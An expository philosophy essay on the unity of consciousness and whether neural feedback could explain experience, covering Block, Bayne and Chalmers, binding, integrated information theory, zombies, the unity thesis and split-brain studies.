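# Unified experience and whether feedback can explain consciousness

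## What do "unified experience" and "feedback" mean?

The unity of consciousness is the way a person's experiences at one moment belong together. Someone who looks at a tree while a dog barks seems to have one experience that includes both, not two separate experiences. Descartes could find no parts in his own mind and concluded that it could not be material, since anything material has parts. Leibniz, Hume, Kant and William James also wrote about the topic. Philosophers and psychologists almost stopped discussing it early in the twentieth century, but returned to it from the 1960s on. It now matters to neuroscience too, because some theories of consciousness tie experience to feedback, an arrangement in which the parts of a system act back on one another. Whether feedback could explain why experience is unified, or why there is any experience at all, depends a good deal on what the words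 mean, since both "unified" and "feedback" have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with Mary sitting in her car at a red light while a line of protesters crosses. She runs her fingers around the steering wheel and likes its warmth. The radio is playing *Goodnight Irene*, and she thinks it is a good day.

### Experience and access

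There is something it is like for Mary to see the light, and something it is like for her to feel the wheel. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) conceded that he could not define it without going in a circle, so he offered synonyms and examples such as seeing, smelling, tasting and being in pain.

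Access consciousness does have a definition, because it concerns what a state does. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, the rational control of action, and speech. Mary's perception of the light is access-conscious because she can say that the light is red, work out that she has to wait, and keep her foot on the brake. Block did not require speech, because he wanted the definition to allow chimpanzees to have access-conscious states.

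Experience and access nearly always go together, so Block uses unusual cases to distinguish them. In one, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. A sceptic can reply that the noise was available all along but unattended, and that access is defined as requiring only availability. Block's other case is based on blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet some reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. He imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X on that side pops into his thoughts without any visual experience of an X. This would be access without experience, but no such patient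 seems to exist. The cases therefore give stronger support for a difference between the two concepts than for a difference in actual brains.

The conceptual difference is enough to expose a bad inference. Blindsight patients are not conscious of what lies in the blind area, and they also cannot use the information rationally. Several writers concluded that the function of consciousness is to make information usable. Block objected that this is obviously the function of whatever machinery provides access, and that the argument does not show that experience performs it. An argument about unity can make the same mistake if it moves from what a brain can do with two pieces of information to how they feel together.

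### Ways of being unified

*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) applies Block's distinction to unity. Two experiences have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to have them together. Mary sees the light and hears the song, and there is also something it is like for her to see the light while hearing the song. Two states have access unity when the subject can use their contents jointly. Mary may be able to report that the light is red and to report that the song is *Goodnight Irene*, but access unity also requires that she can report, or reason from, the two together.

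Access unity can fail. In an experiment George Sperling published in 1960, people saw a grid of twelve letters, three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. A tone then told them which row to report, and they got 3.3 of its four letters right on average, whichever row it was. Since the tone came after the letters had gone, roughly ten of the twelve must have been available when it sounded. Yet when asked to report the whole grid, people averaged only 4.5 letters. On what Bayne and Chalmers consider the natural reading, people could access each row but not all three together. They allow that people may instead have had access to the whole grid for an instant and lost it by reporting. Either way, a system with such a bottleneck is coherent, so access does not have to be unified. Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to think that phenomenal unity failed as well. Whether people experienced twelve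 sharp letters or twelve hazy patches, there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid.

Three further relations also go by the name of unity.

Experiences have object unity when they present features of the same thing, as when Mary sees the traffic light's redness and roundness as belonging to one lamp. Most of her experiences are not related in this way, since the song, for example, is not a feature of the lamp.

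Spatial unity holds between experiences that place their objects in a common space. For example, Mary feels the wheel as being in front of her and nearer than the protesters. This kind of unity covers more experiences, but a mood or the thought that it is a good day has no obvious location.

Experiences have subject unity when they belong to the same subject at the same time. All of Mary's experiences at a given time are trivially unified in this sense, because they are all hers. The unity thesis claims that all of a subject's conscious states at a time are necessarily unified. To debate it, philosophers need a relation that applies as broadly as subject unity but does not hold by definition. Bayne and Chalmers think phenomenal unity is the best candidate.

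### Why binding is a different problem

Neuroscientists who study how the brain assembles a perceived world often start with binding. Suppose a red square moves to the right while a blue circle moves to the left. Different areas of the visual cortex respond to colour, shape and motion, so the brain has to match the red with the square and the blue with the circle, or people would regularly report blue squares. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that the brain does this through timing, with groups of neurons that represent features of one object oscillating in step, at 35 to 75 cycles per second, and out of step with the groups for other objects.

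Bayne and Chalmers distinguish two binding problems. The first is an engineering question about how separately represented information comes to guide speech and behaviour jointly. The second is why a person experiences a colour and a shape as belonging to one thing. A complete answer to the first could leave the second unanswered.

Both, however, concern single objects, whereas Mary's whole experience includes several. If her brain bound features perfectly, she would experience a round red lamp, a warm wheel and a melody, each properly assembled, but this wouldn't explain why she experiences the lamp together with the melody. Binding can also fail while experience stays unified. For example, an echo can make a car's noise seem to come from behind a listener who sees the car ahead. The noise and the shape are then unbound, but the listener still has both in one experience. Binding may also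 occur without any experience, as Chalmers (1995) suggested in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, in reply to Crick and Koch. So a finding that feedback helps join colour to shape would be evidence about object unity, and we would need a further argument to draw a conclusion about phenomenal unity.

### Feedforward and feedback

A simple network might have three units, A, B and C, each either on or off, with an arrow from A to B and another from B to C. A takes input from outside. At every tick of a clock, A copies the input from one tick earlier, and B and C each copy the previous unit's state from one tick earlier. A single pulse of input switches on A, then B, then C, and then it is gone. C's current state depends only on the input three ticks ago.

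This is a feedforward system. Such a system can have thousands of units and any amount of branching, as long as no path of arrows leads from a unit back to itself. *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* (2022) states that one can therefore trace the state of every unit back to the inputs alone, however complicated the function.

Suppose we add an arrow from C back to B, so that B switches on whenever A or C was on one tick earlier. The pulse reaches B and then C, and C switches B on again. B and C keep switching on alternately forever, even after the input stops. To work out B's state, we now need to know its state two ticks ago or every input since the start. The added arrow is feedback, which neuroscientists also call recurrence, and it makes B and C a loop. Feedback is very common in the brain. For example, areas of the visual cortex that receive signals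 from earlier areas also send signals back to them.

Feedback can also run through the outside world. When Mary turns the wheel, its movement changes what her fingers feel, which changes how she turns it. A machine with purely feedforward insides could take part in a loop like that. Theories that tie experience to feedback generally mean loops inside the system. Integrated information theory (IIT), for example, identifies an experience with a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) explicitly counts only how the parts of the system interact with one another, not how the system interacts with its environment.

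"Feedback" is also ambiguous in a subtler way that matters for computers. A program can simulate the loop between B and C on a chip that is wired quite differently. Does that system have the feedback? Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) note in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that several theories of consciousness allow either answer. One is recurrent processing theory, Victor Lamme's proposal that perception becomes conscious when higher sensory areas signal back to lower ones. A reader can take the recurrence as a feature of the computation, which any suitable machine could run, or of the physical causes themselves.

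The two readings reflect two general views. The first, functionalism, is that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning how it relates to sensory inputs, other internal states and behaviour. Anything that fills the role counts, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The second is that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system act on one another. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) called views of this kind "causal structure theories" and included both Lamme's theory and IIT among them. On this second view, two systems can do exactly the same things even if only one of them is conscious.

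The views can disagree over small differences between systems. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small networks that produce the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The networks differ in which parts act on which, so according to IIT's postulates they also differ in experience. A functionalist would need some reason to think that this difference matters to experience.

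### Four claims about feedback

"Feedback underlies conscious experience" sounds like one claim and can express at least four.

A claim that links feedback to consciousness may report a correlation. Suppose that whenever Mary notices the red light, signals run back from higher to lower visual areas, and whenever she misses it, they don't. Feedback would then be a candidate for a neural correlate of consciousness, meaning brain activity that reliably goes with a conscious state. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) gives the stricter textbook definition, which is the minimal neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for a specific experience. Albantakis adds that a mechanism which allows reliable inferences about healthy adult humans may not allow them about infants, other animals or machines, which might lack the mechanism and support a similar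 experience in another way.

The sentence may instead mean that feedback is necessary for experience. One conscious feedforward system would refute this claim, but finding conscious brains with feedback can't prove it, no matter how many we find.

It may mean that feedback is sufficient, so any system with feedback has experience. Doerig and colleagues read Lamme as holding that recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient. Taken literally, the sufficiency claim implies that the loop between B and C has experience, and anyone who finds that absurd has to say what kind of feedback, or how much, is enough.

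The claim that feedback "suffices" for experience has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a law of nature ensures that experience accompanies feedback, just as a law of nature makes a stone fall when it is released near the ground. A world with different laws, where the stone hovers, still seems possible. On the stronger reading, experience accompanies feedback in every possible world, just as water is present wherever H2O is, because water is H2O. Even dualists, who think experience is something over and above the physical, can accept the weaker claim, but physicalists, who think it is not, need the stronger one. Experiments can't show which reading is correct, since they all take place in a world with the actual laws.

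Finally, the sentence may mean that feedback explains experience, so that someone who understood the feedback would understand why there is experience. This does not follow from correlation, or even from sufficiency by law, because a law can hold without anyone understanding why it does. Feedback could also explain experience without being necessary for it, just as a spark can explain a fire although fires also start in other ways.

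### The hard problem and three kinds of zombie

The claim that feedback can explain consciousness faces what Chalmers in 1995 called the hard problem of consciousness. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how a mind does things such as discriminate stimuli, report its states and direct attention. An easy problem is solved by specifying a mechanism that performs the function. For example, once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, nothing was left to explain about why it was a gene. Chalmers argued that explaining the mind's functions still leaves open why the processing comes with any experience at all. His easy problems include how a cognitive system integrates information, which is what feedback seems well suited to explain. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that anything remains to explain once the easy problems are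 solved.

Discussions of the hard problem often use zombies, imaginary beings that duplicate a conscious being in some respect but have no experience. It matters a great deal which respect this is. *Varieties of zombiehood* (1995) distinguished three kinds of zombie to show that one argument against physicalism was invalid, and the distinctions below serve a similar purpose.

A physical zombie is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a conscious being but has no conscious experience. Mary's physical zombie would sit at the same light and hum the same song. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) writes that such beings probably cannot exist under our laws of nature. But the zombie argument against physicalism requires only that they exist in some possible world.

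A functional zombie has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience, and it may be made of different material. Block's example is a robot whose silicon brain performs the same computations as a person's but supports no experience. If functionalism is true, such a robot is impossible. Physicalists who are not functionalists can accept that it is possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* observes that many do.

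A behavioural zombie shares only the behaviour. Its insides may be organised in any way that produces the right movements and words.

Mary's physical zombie has every feedback loop that she has. Her functional zombie has them only if the functional description is detailed enough to include them, and her behavioural zombie may have none. Someone who ties experience to feedback can therefore accept that behavioural zombies are possible. On that view, a feedforward machine that drove and talked exactly as Mary does would be a behavioural zombie.

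## Is experience unified by definition?

Mary's experiences of the light, the wheel and the song are unified. This might be a fact about human brains that could have been otherwise, or it might be part of what it is to have experiences. According to the unity thesis, the second is true, because a subject's conscious states at any one time are necessarily unified. Bayne and Chalmers find the thesis plausible but do not claim to have proved it.

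The word "necessarily" matters to any theory that starts from unity, because if unity were only typical of healthy human brains, we couldn't infer from it what every conscious system must be like. But the unity thesis may be necessary only by definition, just as bachelors are necessarily unmarried, and in that case we would learn nothing about experience from it.

### One state that includes the others

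Bayne and Chalmers explain unity through a relation they call subsumption. One conscious state subsumes another when what it is like to be in the second is an aspect of what it is like to be in the first. Mary's experience of seeing the light while hearing the song subsumes her experience of the light. If the thesis is true, one state subsumes every conscious state she has at that moment and amounts to what it is like to be her then. Bayne (2010) calls this her total conscious state in *The Phenomenal Field*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, and defines it as a state subsumed only by itself.

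The parts of a total state can conflict. Mary may see two lines as unequal while correctly judging that they are the same length, and her total state includes both the appearance and the judgement. The total state also need not correspond to activity in one place in the brain. Experiences may alter one another, too. If the red light makes the song sound sadder, the total state includes the song sounding that way.

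The thesis makes a substantive claim, though it can look empty because anyone who is in state A and also in state B is automatically in the state A-and-B. It claims that when A and B are conscious states, A-and-B is a conscious state too, with something it is like to be in it. This doesn't follow automatically, because two states of a certain kind do not always add up to a state of that kind. Talking with Ann is talking with exactly one person, and so is talking with Bob, but talking with both is not. Mathematicians call a set closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member, as adding two whole numbers always gives a whole number. The central claim is that conscious states are closed under conjunction, in the sense that if C is the conjunction of all the conscious states a subject has at a time, then C is itself a conscious state.

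This version has the advantage of needing only ordinary logic, whereas subsumption is an intuitive notion. The two versions can differ. Suppose that a certain shoulder pain can occur only alongside a headache. Having the shoulder pain then guarantees having the headache, but the shoulder pain doesn't include the headache as an aspect. Bayne and Chalmers argue that such cases are not a problem, because experiences that depend on one another in this way are, if anything, more likely to be unified than independent ones. If the thesis fails anywhere, it should already fail for independent experiences, where the two versions agree.

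The philosopher Michael Tye, who thinks that a whole stream of consciousness is a single experience, objected that accounts of this sort lead to an infinite regress. If unity affects what Mary's experience is like, he argued, she must experience the unity. Something must then unify that extra experience with the rest, and so on. Bayne replies in *Phenomenal Unity* (2010), the next chapter of the same book, that unity is a way of having experiences, not a further thing that a person experiences. What it is like for Mary to have her experiences together would differ from what it is like to have them separately, even though having them together adds no sensation of togetherness.

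### Trying to imagine disunity

The main argument for the thesis is that disunity is hard to imagine. When we try to imagine that Mary sees the light and hears the song at the same moment, but that there is nothing it is like for her to do both, we tend to imagine two experiences, one of a light and one of a song, each unified, as if they belonged to two people. Bayne and Chalmers take this difficulty as some reason, though not a decisive one, to think that disunity is impossible. Proponents of integrated information theory use the same exercise to support their axiom that every experience is unitary, which they then translate into a requirement on physical systems.

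The exercise could support either of two claims, but it supports one much more strongly than the other. The first is that every single experience is unified, which follows almost entirely from how we count experiences. Masrour (2020) points out in *The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* that something similar holds of almost everything that has parts. A nose and two eyes that belong to one face stand in whatever relation makes them parts of that face, so every face is unified as a face. Likewise, we don't count two experiences as parts of one experience unless they are unified, so we never come across a disunified one.

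The other claim, which the unity thesis requires, is that all the experiences of one subject are unified with each other. Trying to imagine a disunified experience doesn't settle this. Someone who tries, and ends up imagining two unified experiences, can still ask whether a single subject could have both at once. Read as a claim about each experience, IIT's axiom is therefore harder to doubt than the unity thesis, but it's also less clear that anything interesting follows from it.

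Even for the second claim, failures of imagination vary in what they show. Bayne borrows a distinction from James Van Cleve. A scenario is strongly inconceivable to someone who seems to see that it is impossible, as with a square circle, and weakly inconceivable to someone who merely fails to see that it is possible. Weak inconceivability proves little. For example, someone who thinks for a minute about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, sees neither that it is true nor that it could be false. This shows only that a minute's thought was not enough to settle the question.

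Bayne believes that disunity is at most weakly inconceivable, and he doubts that introspection could show more. A person may find that her own experience is always unified, but she cannot tell from this whether unity belongs to consciousness as such or only to the way human minds work. This seems to me the strongest objection to treating unity as self-evident.

The introspective evidence has weaknesses of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on unity mentions that introspection may have a bottleneck that experience lacks, that it may be unable to detect disunity, and that it may unify experiences that were separate before. The last possibility is the most awkward, because when Mary checks whether she experiences the light and the song together, she attends to both, and her attending may be what brings them together. Her checking therefore can't show whether they were unified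 beforehand.

### When one experience overlaps two others

Experience could fail to be unified by splitting into two streams that have nothing in common. A stranger possibility is partial unity. Let P1 be Mary's experience of the light, P2 her experience of the warm wheel and P3 her experience of the song. Suppose there is something it is like for her to have P1 and P2 together, and something it is like to have P2 and P3 together, but nothing it is like to have P1 and P3 together. Then no state subsumes all three, and if Mary is one subject, the unity thesis is false.

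The case requires a single experience of warmth that goes with both the light and the song. If Mary had two experiences of warmth that felt exactly alike, she would have two separate streams, each fully unified, as in the clean break.

The relation logically allows the pattern. Ann can live next door to Bob, and Bob next door to Carol, without Ann living next door to Carol. Experiences that follow one another may behave like this. Someone who hears the notes do, re and mi may hear do together with re, and re together with mi, but not do together with mi, because do has faded by the time mi sounds. The philosopher Barry Dainton accepts this for successive experiences but denies that it can happen among simultaneous ones. Michael Lockwood suggested in 1989 that it could, but later had doubts.

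One argument against Lockwood is that if a subject could be partially unified, we should be able to imagine being one from the inside, and we cannot. Lockwood replied that we can, by imagining having P1 with P2 and then imagining having P2 with P3. Bayne thinks this fails. To imagine an experience from the inside is to put oneself into a state that resembles it, and two such states in a row resemble the life of someone whose experience changes, not of someone who has both combinations at once. He therefore accepts that we cannot imagine partial unity from the inside, but he rejects the claim that we should be able to if it were possible, because we can imagine only a small part of what is possible. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be a bat that finds its way by echoes, and this is no reason to think that bats feel nothing. Only a disunified subject could imagine disunity from the inside,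 so we should expect to fail whether or not such subjects are possible.

Susan Hurley went further and argued that there couldn't be anything it is like to be partially unified. There is something it is like to have P1 with P2 and something it is like to have P2 with P3, but there is no overall perspective for anyone to imagine. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such a case is incoherent, but they don't derive a contradiction from it. Bayne later accepts partial unity as a possible structure for consciousness, though he regards it with suspicion. That seems right, because partial unity is a logical possibility until someone derives a contradiction from it. The only quick way to do so is to assume that P1 and P3 can't belong to the same subject unless they are unified.

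### Counting subjects by counting streams

That assumption is central to an argument that the unity thesis is true but trivial. Duindam (2020) argues in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* that the thesis has no clear meaning until we say what a subject is, and that every plausible account of a subject makes the thesis true by definition. The argument has five steps.

1. The thesis is supposed to cover every possible conscious being. "Subject" therefore cannot mean "human being" or "person". It cannot mean "thing that thinks" either, since a creature might feel without thinking.
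2. What remains is something like "conscious mind".
3. To apply the thesis, we have to be able to count conscious minds. Suppose one head contained two sets of experiences, with something it is like to have each set and nothing it is like to have both. We would have found two minds in that head.
4. So there is one mind wherever there is one thing it is like to be it or, in other words, one unified stream of consciousness.
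5. If we put this definition into the thesis, we get: necessarily, any unified stream of consciousness is unified.

Nobody has to study brains or experiences to know this, and no discovery could count against it.

Masrour reaches a similar result with a different argument. If a subject is a being with beliefs and desires, he argues, the thesis is probably false, because many philosophers think that one such being can have two streams of consciousness after an operation that separates the halves of the brain. If a subject is instead a perspective to which experiences are present, the thesis avoids this problem but says too little. If Mary's experiences were separated, so that the light was present to one perspective, the warmth to a second and the song to a third, each of these three subjects would have a perfectly unified consciousness with one item in it. The thesis would be just as true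 in that case, so it cannot be what we noticed about Mary.

Bayne and Chalmers answer the charge of triviality by comparing experiences with beliefs. A man may believe that the bank shuts at noon on Saturdays and that today is Saturday, yet still set off for the bank at one o'clock because he has never put the two beliefs together. The conjunction of two belief states is therefore not always a belief state. If the conjunction of two experiences is always an experience, then experience differs substantially from belief. Even if this difference follows from our concept of experience, we learn of it by comparing that concept with others.

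The reply works against anyone who thinks the thesis is a mere point of logic, but I don't think it answers Duindam. The closure claim is about the experiences of one subject, and the meaning of "subject" is what is in dispute. We could similarly define a "believer" as a largest set of beliefs that is closed under conjunction. A believer's beliefs would then be closed under conjunction by definition, and the man on his way to the bank would be two believers. This is absurd because we already have another way of counting believers, by which he is one man with one body and one history of learning things and acting on them. The dispute about the unity thesis therefore depends on whether we have another way of counting subjects of experience.

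Duindam considers counting a set of experiences as one subject if each is unified with at least one other in the set. P1, P2 and P3 would then belong to a single subject that was not fully unified, so the unity thesis could turn out to be false. Duindam rejects this definition because it rules out in advance that two subjects might share an experience, which the philosopher Luke Roelofs has argued is coherent. On the sharing view, one subject has P1 and P2, another has P2 and P3, and they share P2, a single feeling of warmth. But if we shouldn't settle by definition whether subjects can share experiences, it's hard to see why we should settle by definition whether a subject can be disunified, as Duindam's preferred definition does.

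### Counting human beings instead

In *The Phenomenal Field*, Bayne counts each human animal as one subject, however many streams of consciousness it has. The thesis is then not true by definition, since one animal could have two streams.

He also weakens the word "necessarily". He denies that human unity is a conceptual or metaphysical truth, and he doesn't even claim that the laws of nature guarantee it. Surgery or evolution might some day divide a stream of consciousness, and other species may already have divided ones. He claims that we have no good reason to think any human being's consciousness has ever been divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this weaker necessity as biological, in the sense that unity is part of how human beings are designed. Having two kidneys is presumably part of our design in the same sense, even though some people are born with one.

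Duindam objects that this is a new thesis under an old name, and the objection seems fair. The older thesis was about any possible subject, while the newer one is about human psychology. Evidence can support or undermine the newer thesis, and the disputed results of split-brain surgery bear on it directly. But it cannot serve as an axiom about every conscious system, because Bayne allows exceptions to it. The older, definitional thesis has no exceptions and could serve as an axiom, but it contains no information about how any system works. An argument from unity to a conclusion about physical organisation, such as the need for feedback, would need other support for that conclusion.

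### Building unity from relations

One can doubt that there is a total state without doubting that experience is unified. It is more natural to say that two cousins are relatives because a chain of parents and children connects them, and that the family exists because of such chains, than to say that they are relatives because they belong to the family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of unity in the same way. On "oneness-first" views, including Bayne's, experiences are unified because they belong to one whole, while "relation-first" views treat the relations among experiences as more basic.

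Dainton holds the simplest relation-first view. He calls the relation co-consciousness and thinks we cannot analyse it further. Christopher Hill objects that we should accept an unexplained relation only if it explains more than its rivals do, and that Dainton hasn't shown that co-consciousness does.

Masrour tries to explain the relation. On his view, two experiences are unified because a chain of experienced relations connects them. Looking out of his window, he hears the tune of an ice-cream truck, sees the truck go by, and experiences the tune as coming from the truck. This experience of a relation links the other two. The tune also makes him nostalgic, and he experiences it as the cause of the feeling. Nothing links the nostalgia directly to the sight of the truck, but a chain connects them through the tune. If two streams of experience merged, a chain could run forward from one stream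 into the merged one and then back into the other. This would unify experiences that were separate before the merger, so he excludes chains that turn back in time.

Masrour's account rules out partial unity at a single moment. If one chain connects P1 with P2 at that moment and another connects P2 with P3, the two together connect P1 with P3. But someone who takes the possibility of partial unity seriously will probably say that Masrour has analysed something weaker than having two experiences together. Even if a chain connects the light to the song through the warm wheel, it isn't obvious that Mary experiences the light with the song. Dainton's relation isn't transitive by definition, so he has to argue separately that it is transitive among simultaneous experiences.

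Because experiences are linked in chains, no single experience has to include all the others. Masrour compares this to mountains, which can form a range without the range being a mountain. He then proposes replacing the unity thesis with the claim that, necessarily, every experience is unified with some other experience that is neither part of it nor contains it. In other words, there are no lonely experiences. This claim doesn't mention subjects, so it doesn't matter how we count them, and Duindam's objection doesn't apply. A simple creature whose whole mental life was one plain ache would refute the claim. Masrour's evidence is that he has never had a lonely experience and has no reason to think that other subjects differ. That is thin support for a claim about all possible experience, and he leaves explaining why it should be true to future work.

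### Unity as a test for theories of consciousness

Bayne and Chalmers use the unity thesis to argue against several well-known theories. One is David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious if and only if the subject has a suitable thought about it, such as "I am in that state". On this theory, Mary's perception of the light would be conscious because she thinks that she is seeing a red light, although she usually doesn't notice this thought.

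Mary might have the thought "I am in A" and the thought "I am in B" without the thought "I am in A and B", just as the man on his way to the bank failed to join his two beliefs. According to the higher-order thought theory, A and B would then each be conscious, but A-and-B would not be. The theory can explain unity by saying that two states are unified when a single thought covers both, but this makes unity depend on whether Mary happens to have that thought. If she had dozens of conscious states, she would need a thought that covered them all, and there is no obvious reason why people should always have one. So if the unity thesis is true, the theory is false, and the same argument applies to theories that replace the higher-order thought with an inner perception.

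Many representational theories have the same problem. According to these theories, a state is conscious if it represents something and its content is available in the right way for reasoning and action. If people in Sperling's experiment had access to each row of letters but not to the whole grid, such a theory implies that they experienced each row but not the whole grid. The theorist could restore unity by adding a clause that counts any conjunction of conscious states as conscious, but experience would then be unified only by stipulation.

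Bayne and Chalmers extend the point to any attempt to explain unity by what a system does, such as integrating information. Integration most clearly explains access unity, and a further step is needed to explain how two experiences feel together. It also seems possible for some experiences to occur without the mechanism, whatever it is. Unity would then hold only when the mechanism was working, and the thesis would be false. Both difficulties apply to the proposal that feedback unifies experience by letting brain areas exchange information.

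This argument needs the ambitious form of the unity thesis, which Duindam says has no content. If we count subjects by counting streams, a theory that doesn't unify A and B implies two subjects in one head. This might be hard to believe, but it doesn't contradict the thesis. The reply succeeds given Duindam's definition, but it implies that a lapse of joint thought could create an extra subject.

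Duindam also replies, less convincingly, that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, so Mary may always have a joint thought about A and B without being aware of it. Rosenthal allows that one thought can cover many states at once, which makes this easier to accept. But the unity thesis requires the joint thought to be necessary, and this reply shows only that it is possible. Separate doubts come from Friesen (2014), who argues that neither of the two mental mechanisms in Rosenthal's account can explain certain kinds of conscious unity, and that many of the problems remain when theorists use the same mechanisms outside a higher-order theory.

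Another defence of functional theories concerns what access requires. Mary can whistle the tune on the radio and she can sing it. She has both abilities even though she cannot use them at once. In the same way, a person in Sperling's experiment may be able to report the top row and also the bottom row, even though reporting one uses up the time or memory needed to report the other. On this view, two contents have access unity if both are available for use at the same point in the system. The limit arises later, when the person tries to use them, so failing to report the whole grid would not be a failure of access unity.

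A further part of the defence is that access unity is the only general unity. Mary does experience the lamp's colour and shape as belonging to one thing, and the lamp as being in front of her. Beyond such cases, there is supposedly no feeling of togetherness to explain. When she sees the light and thinks that it is a good day, she is in two states at once, and there is nothing further that it is like to be in both.

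The first half of this defence answers the Sperling case well, since access was always about what is available, not what a person manages to use. But the defence depends heavily on the phrase "the same point in the system". It needs a criterion for when two contents are at the same point, and that criterion can't simply be that they are unified. Finding one will be hard for a brain, where many areas deal with different contents in parallel.

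The second half depends on introspection, where the reports conflict. Hill says he cannot find any experience that includes all his others, and Bayne says we can find one. A thought experiment of Dainton's seems to favour Bayne. He imagines someone whose head is flying through the sky on a toy plane while the body it still controls walks along the bottom of the sea. The sights and the bodily feelings have no definite place in relation to one another, yet it seems the person would have them together. A defender of access unity can accept this description and say that "together" means only that both are available to the same person. I don't see how introspection could settle the matter. If the defender is right, phenomenal unity is not a separate fact that a theory has to explain, and the argument from unity against functional theories loses its main premise.

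### Why there are unified streams at all

We could define subjects so that two streams always make two subjects. Bayne and Chalmers considered this idea and saw that it would explain why no subject has two streams, but not why experiences come in unified streams at all. Experiences could have come in fragments, or in overlapping chains like P1, P2 and P3. Duindam agrees that why experiences are unified is a real question, and describes it as the question of why there are subjects.

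An example William James gave in 1890 shows the gap. Twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. The rule for counting correctly gives twelve subjects, but it doesn't explain what would have to change for there to be one subject who thinks the sentence.

Bayne and Chalmers tentatively suggest that the question seems hard because we start with single experiences and look for something to join them. Their alternative is holism, on which the total state is basic and Mary's experience of the light is an aspect of it that we pick out afterwards. They compare the total state to the wavefunction in quantum physics, which is basic but has a complicated structure. John Searle similarly holds that sights and sounds modify an existing conscious field. Bayne defends holism at length later in his book, and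 argues that if consciousness is necessarily unified, theories that build it up from separate experiences have the wrong starting point.

If holism is true, nothing has to join Mary's experiences together, because they were never separate. This would explain unity within a stream, which the definition of a subject could not do. It would not explain why Mary has one total state rather than two, one for each half of her brain, or why she does not share one with a passenger talking in the next seat. Answering those questions requires finding out which features of a brain give it one stream of experience, and what happens to the stream when those features change.

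## Does experience divide when the brain is divided?

Epilepsy surgery provides the most direct evidence. Since the late 1930s, surgeons have treated some severe epilepsies by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. If a person has one stream of experience because the hemispheres constantly exchange signals, this operation might leave them with two.

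The cut doesn't separate the hemispheres completely. Surgeons originally also cut some smaller bundles, such as the anterior commissure, but in later versions of the operation they cut only the callosum. Either way, most connections below the cortex survive. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), written by a group that includes researchers on both sides of the dispute about these patients, points to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends signals to both. Each hemisphere also keeps its own internal feedback loops. The patient loses most of the direct communication between the two halves of the cortex.

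### What patients say and do

The classic experiment uses the brain's crossed wiring. A patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen while a picture appears to one side, too briefly for the eyes to move to it. The right hemisphere receives whatever is to the left of the dot and controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives whatever is to the right, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech.

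When the picture appears on the right, the patient can name it and point to a matching object with the right hand. When it appears on the left, the patient typically reports seeing nothing, yet the left hand picks out the correct object. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on the left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why he had drawn it.

In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne (2008) discusses a version of the experiment in which two words appear at once, "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says she saw only "ring". With her left hand, she chooses a picture of a key and ignores pictures of a ring and of a key-ring. Each word guides some of what she does, but nothing she does reflects both.

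Bayne rejects one way to avoid the conclusion that she has two streams of experience, which is to deny that the right hemisphere has any. If experience required speech, young children and people who have lost language would have none, and the right hemisphere does things far more complex than the reflex-like behaviour people can carry out unconsciously. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) add in *Unifying control over the body* that the right hemisphere can match a picture to a word or a related object, and hold the picture in memory for a later comparison. This is good evidence that it has access consciousness. To conclude that it also has experience, we have to make the same inference we make about any creature that cannot tell us whether it has experiences.

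Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients drive, hold jobs and report feeling unchanged, and their families seem to see each of them as one person. This is weaker evidence for a single stream of experience than it looks, because patients normally move their eyes and head, so both hemispheres see nearly everything. Two streams with almost the same contents and a shared body might never noticeably conflict. De Haan and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically observed the patients' everyday behaviour in much detail.

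### Exceptions to the classic pattern

Even in the laboratory, the division is incomplete. Most patients cannot say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. But they can judge whether two tilted line segments, one on each side, would join up if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession, one on each side, create an impression of movement.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested the classic pattern more systematically in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. They studied two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole callosum. In five experiments, the patients detected, located, matched or named dots, shapes and pictures on either side of the screen, answering aloud or with either hand. As expected, they could not compare things on opposite sides of the screen. But they performed well above chance wherever the stimulus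 appeared and however they answered. This held even when they were highly confident, and the researchers took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception.

The side of the screen still mattered. De Haan and colleagues describe one patient who was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and to verbal labels when they appeared on the right. The hemisphere that saw the picture affected how well he did, but the hand or voice that gave the answer did not. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, interpret such results as showing one conscious agent with split perception.

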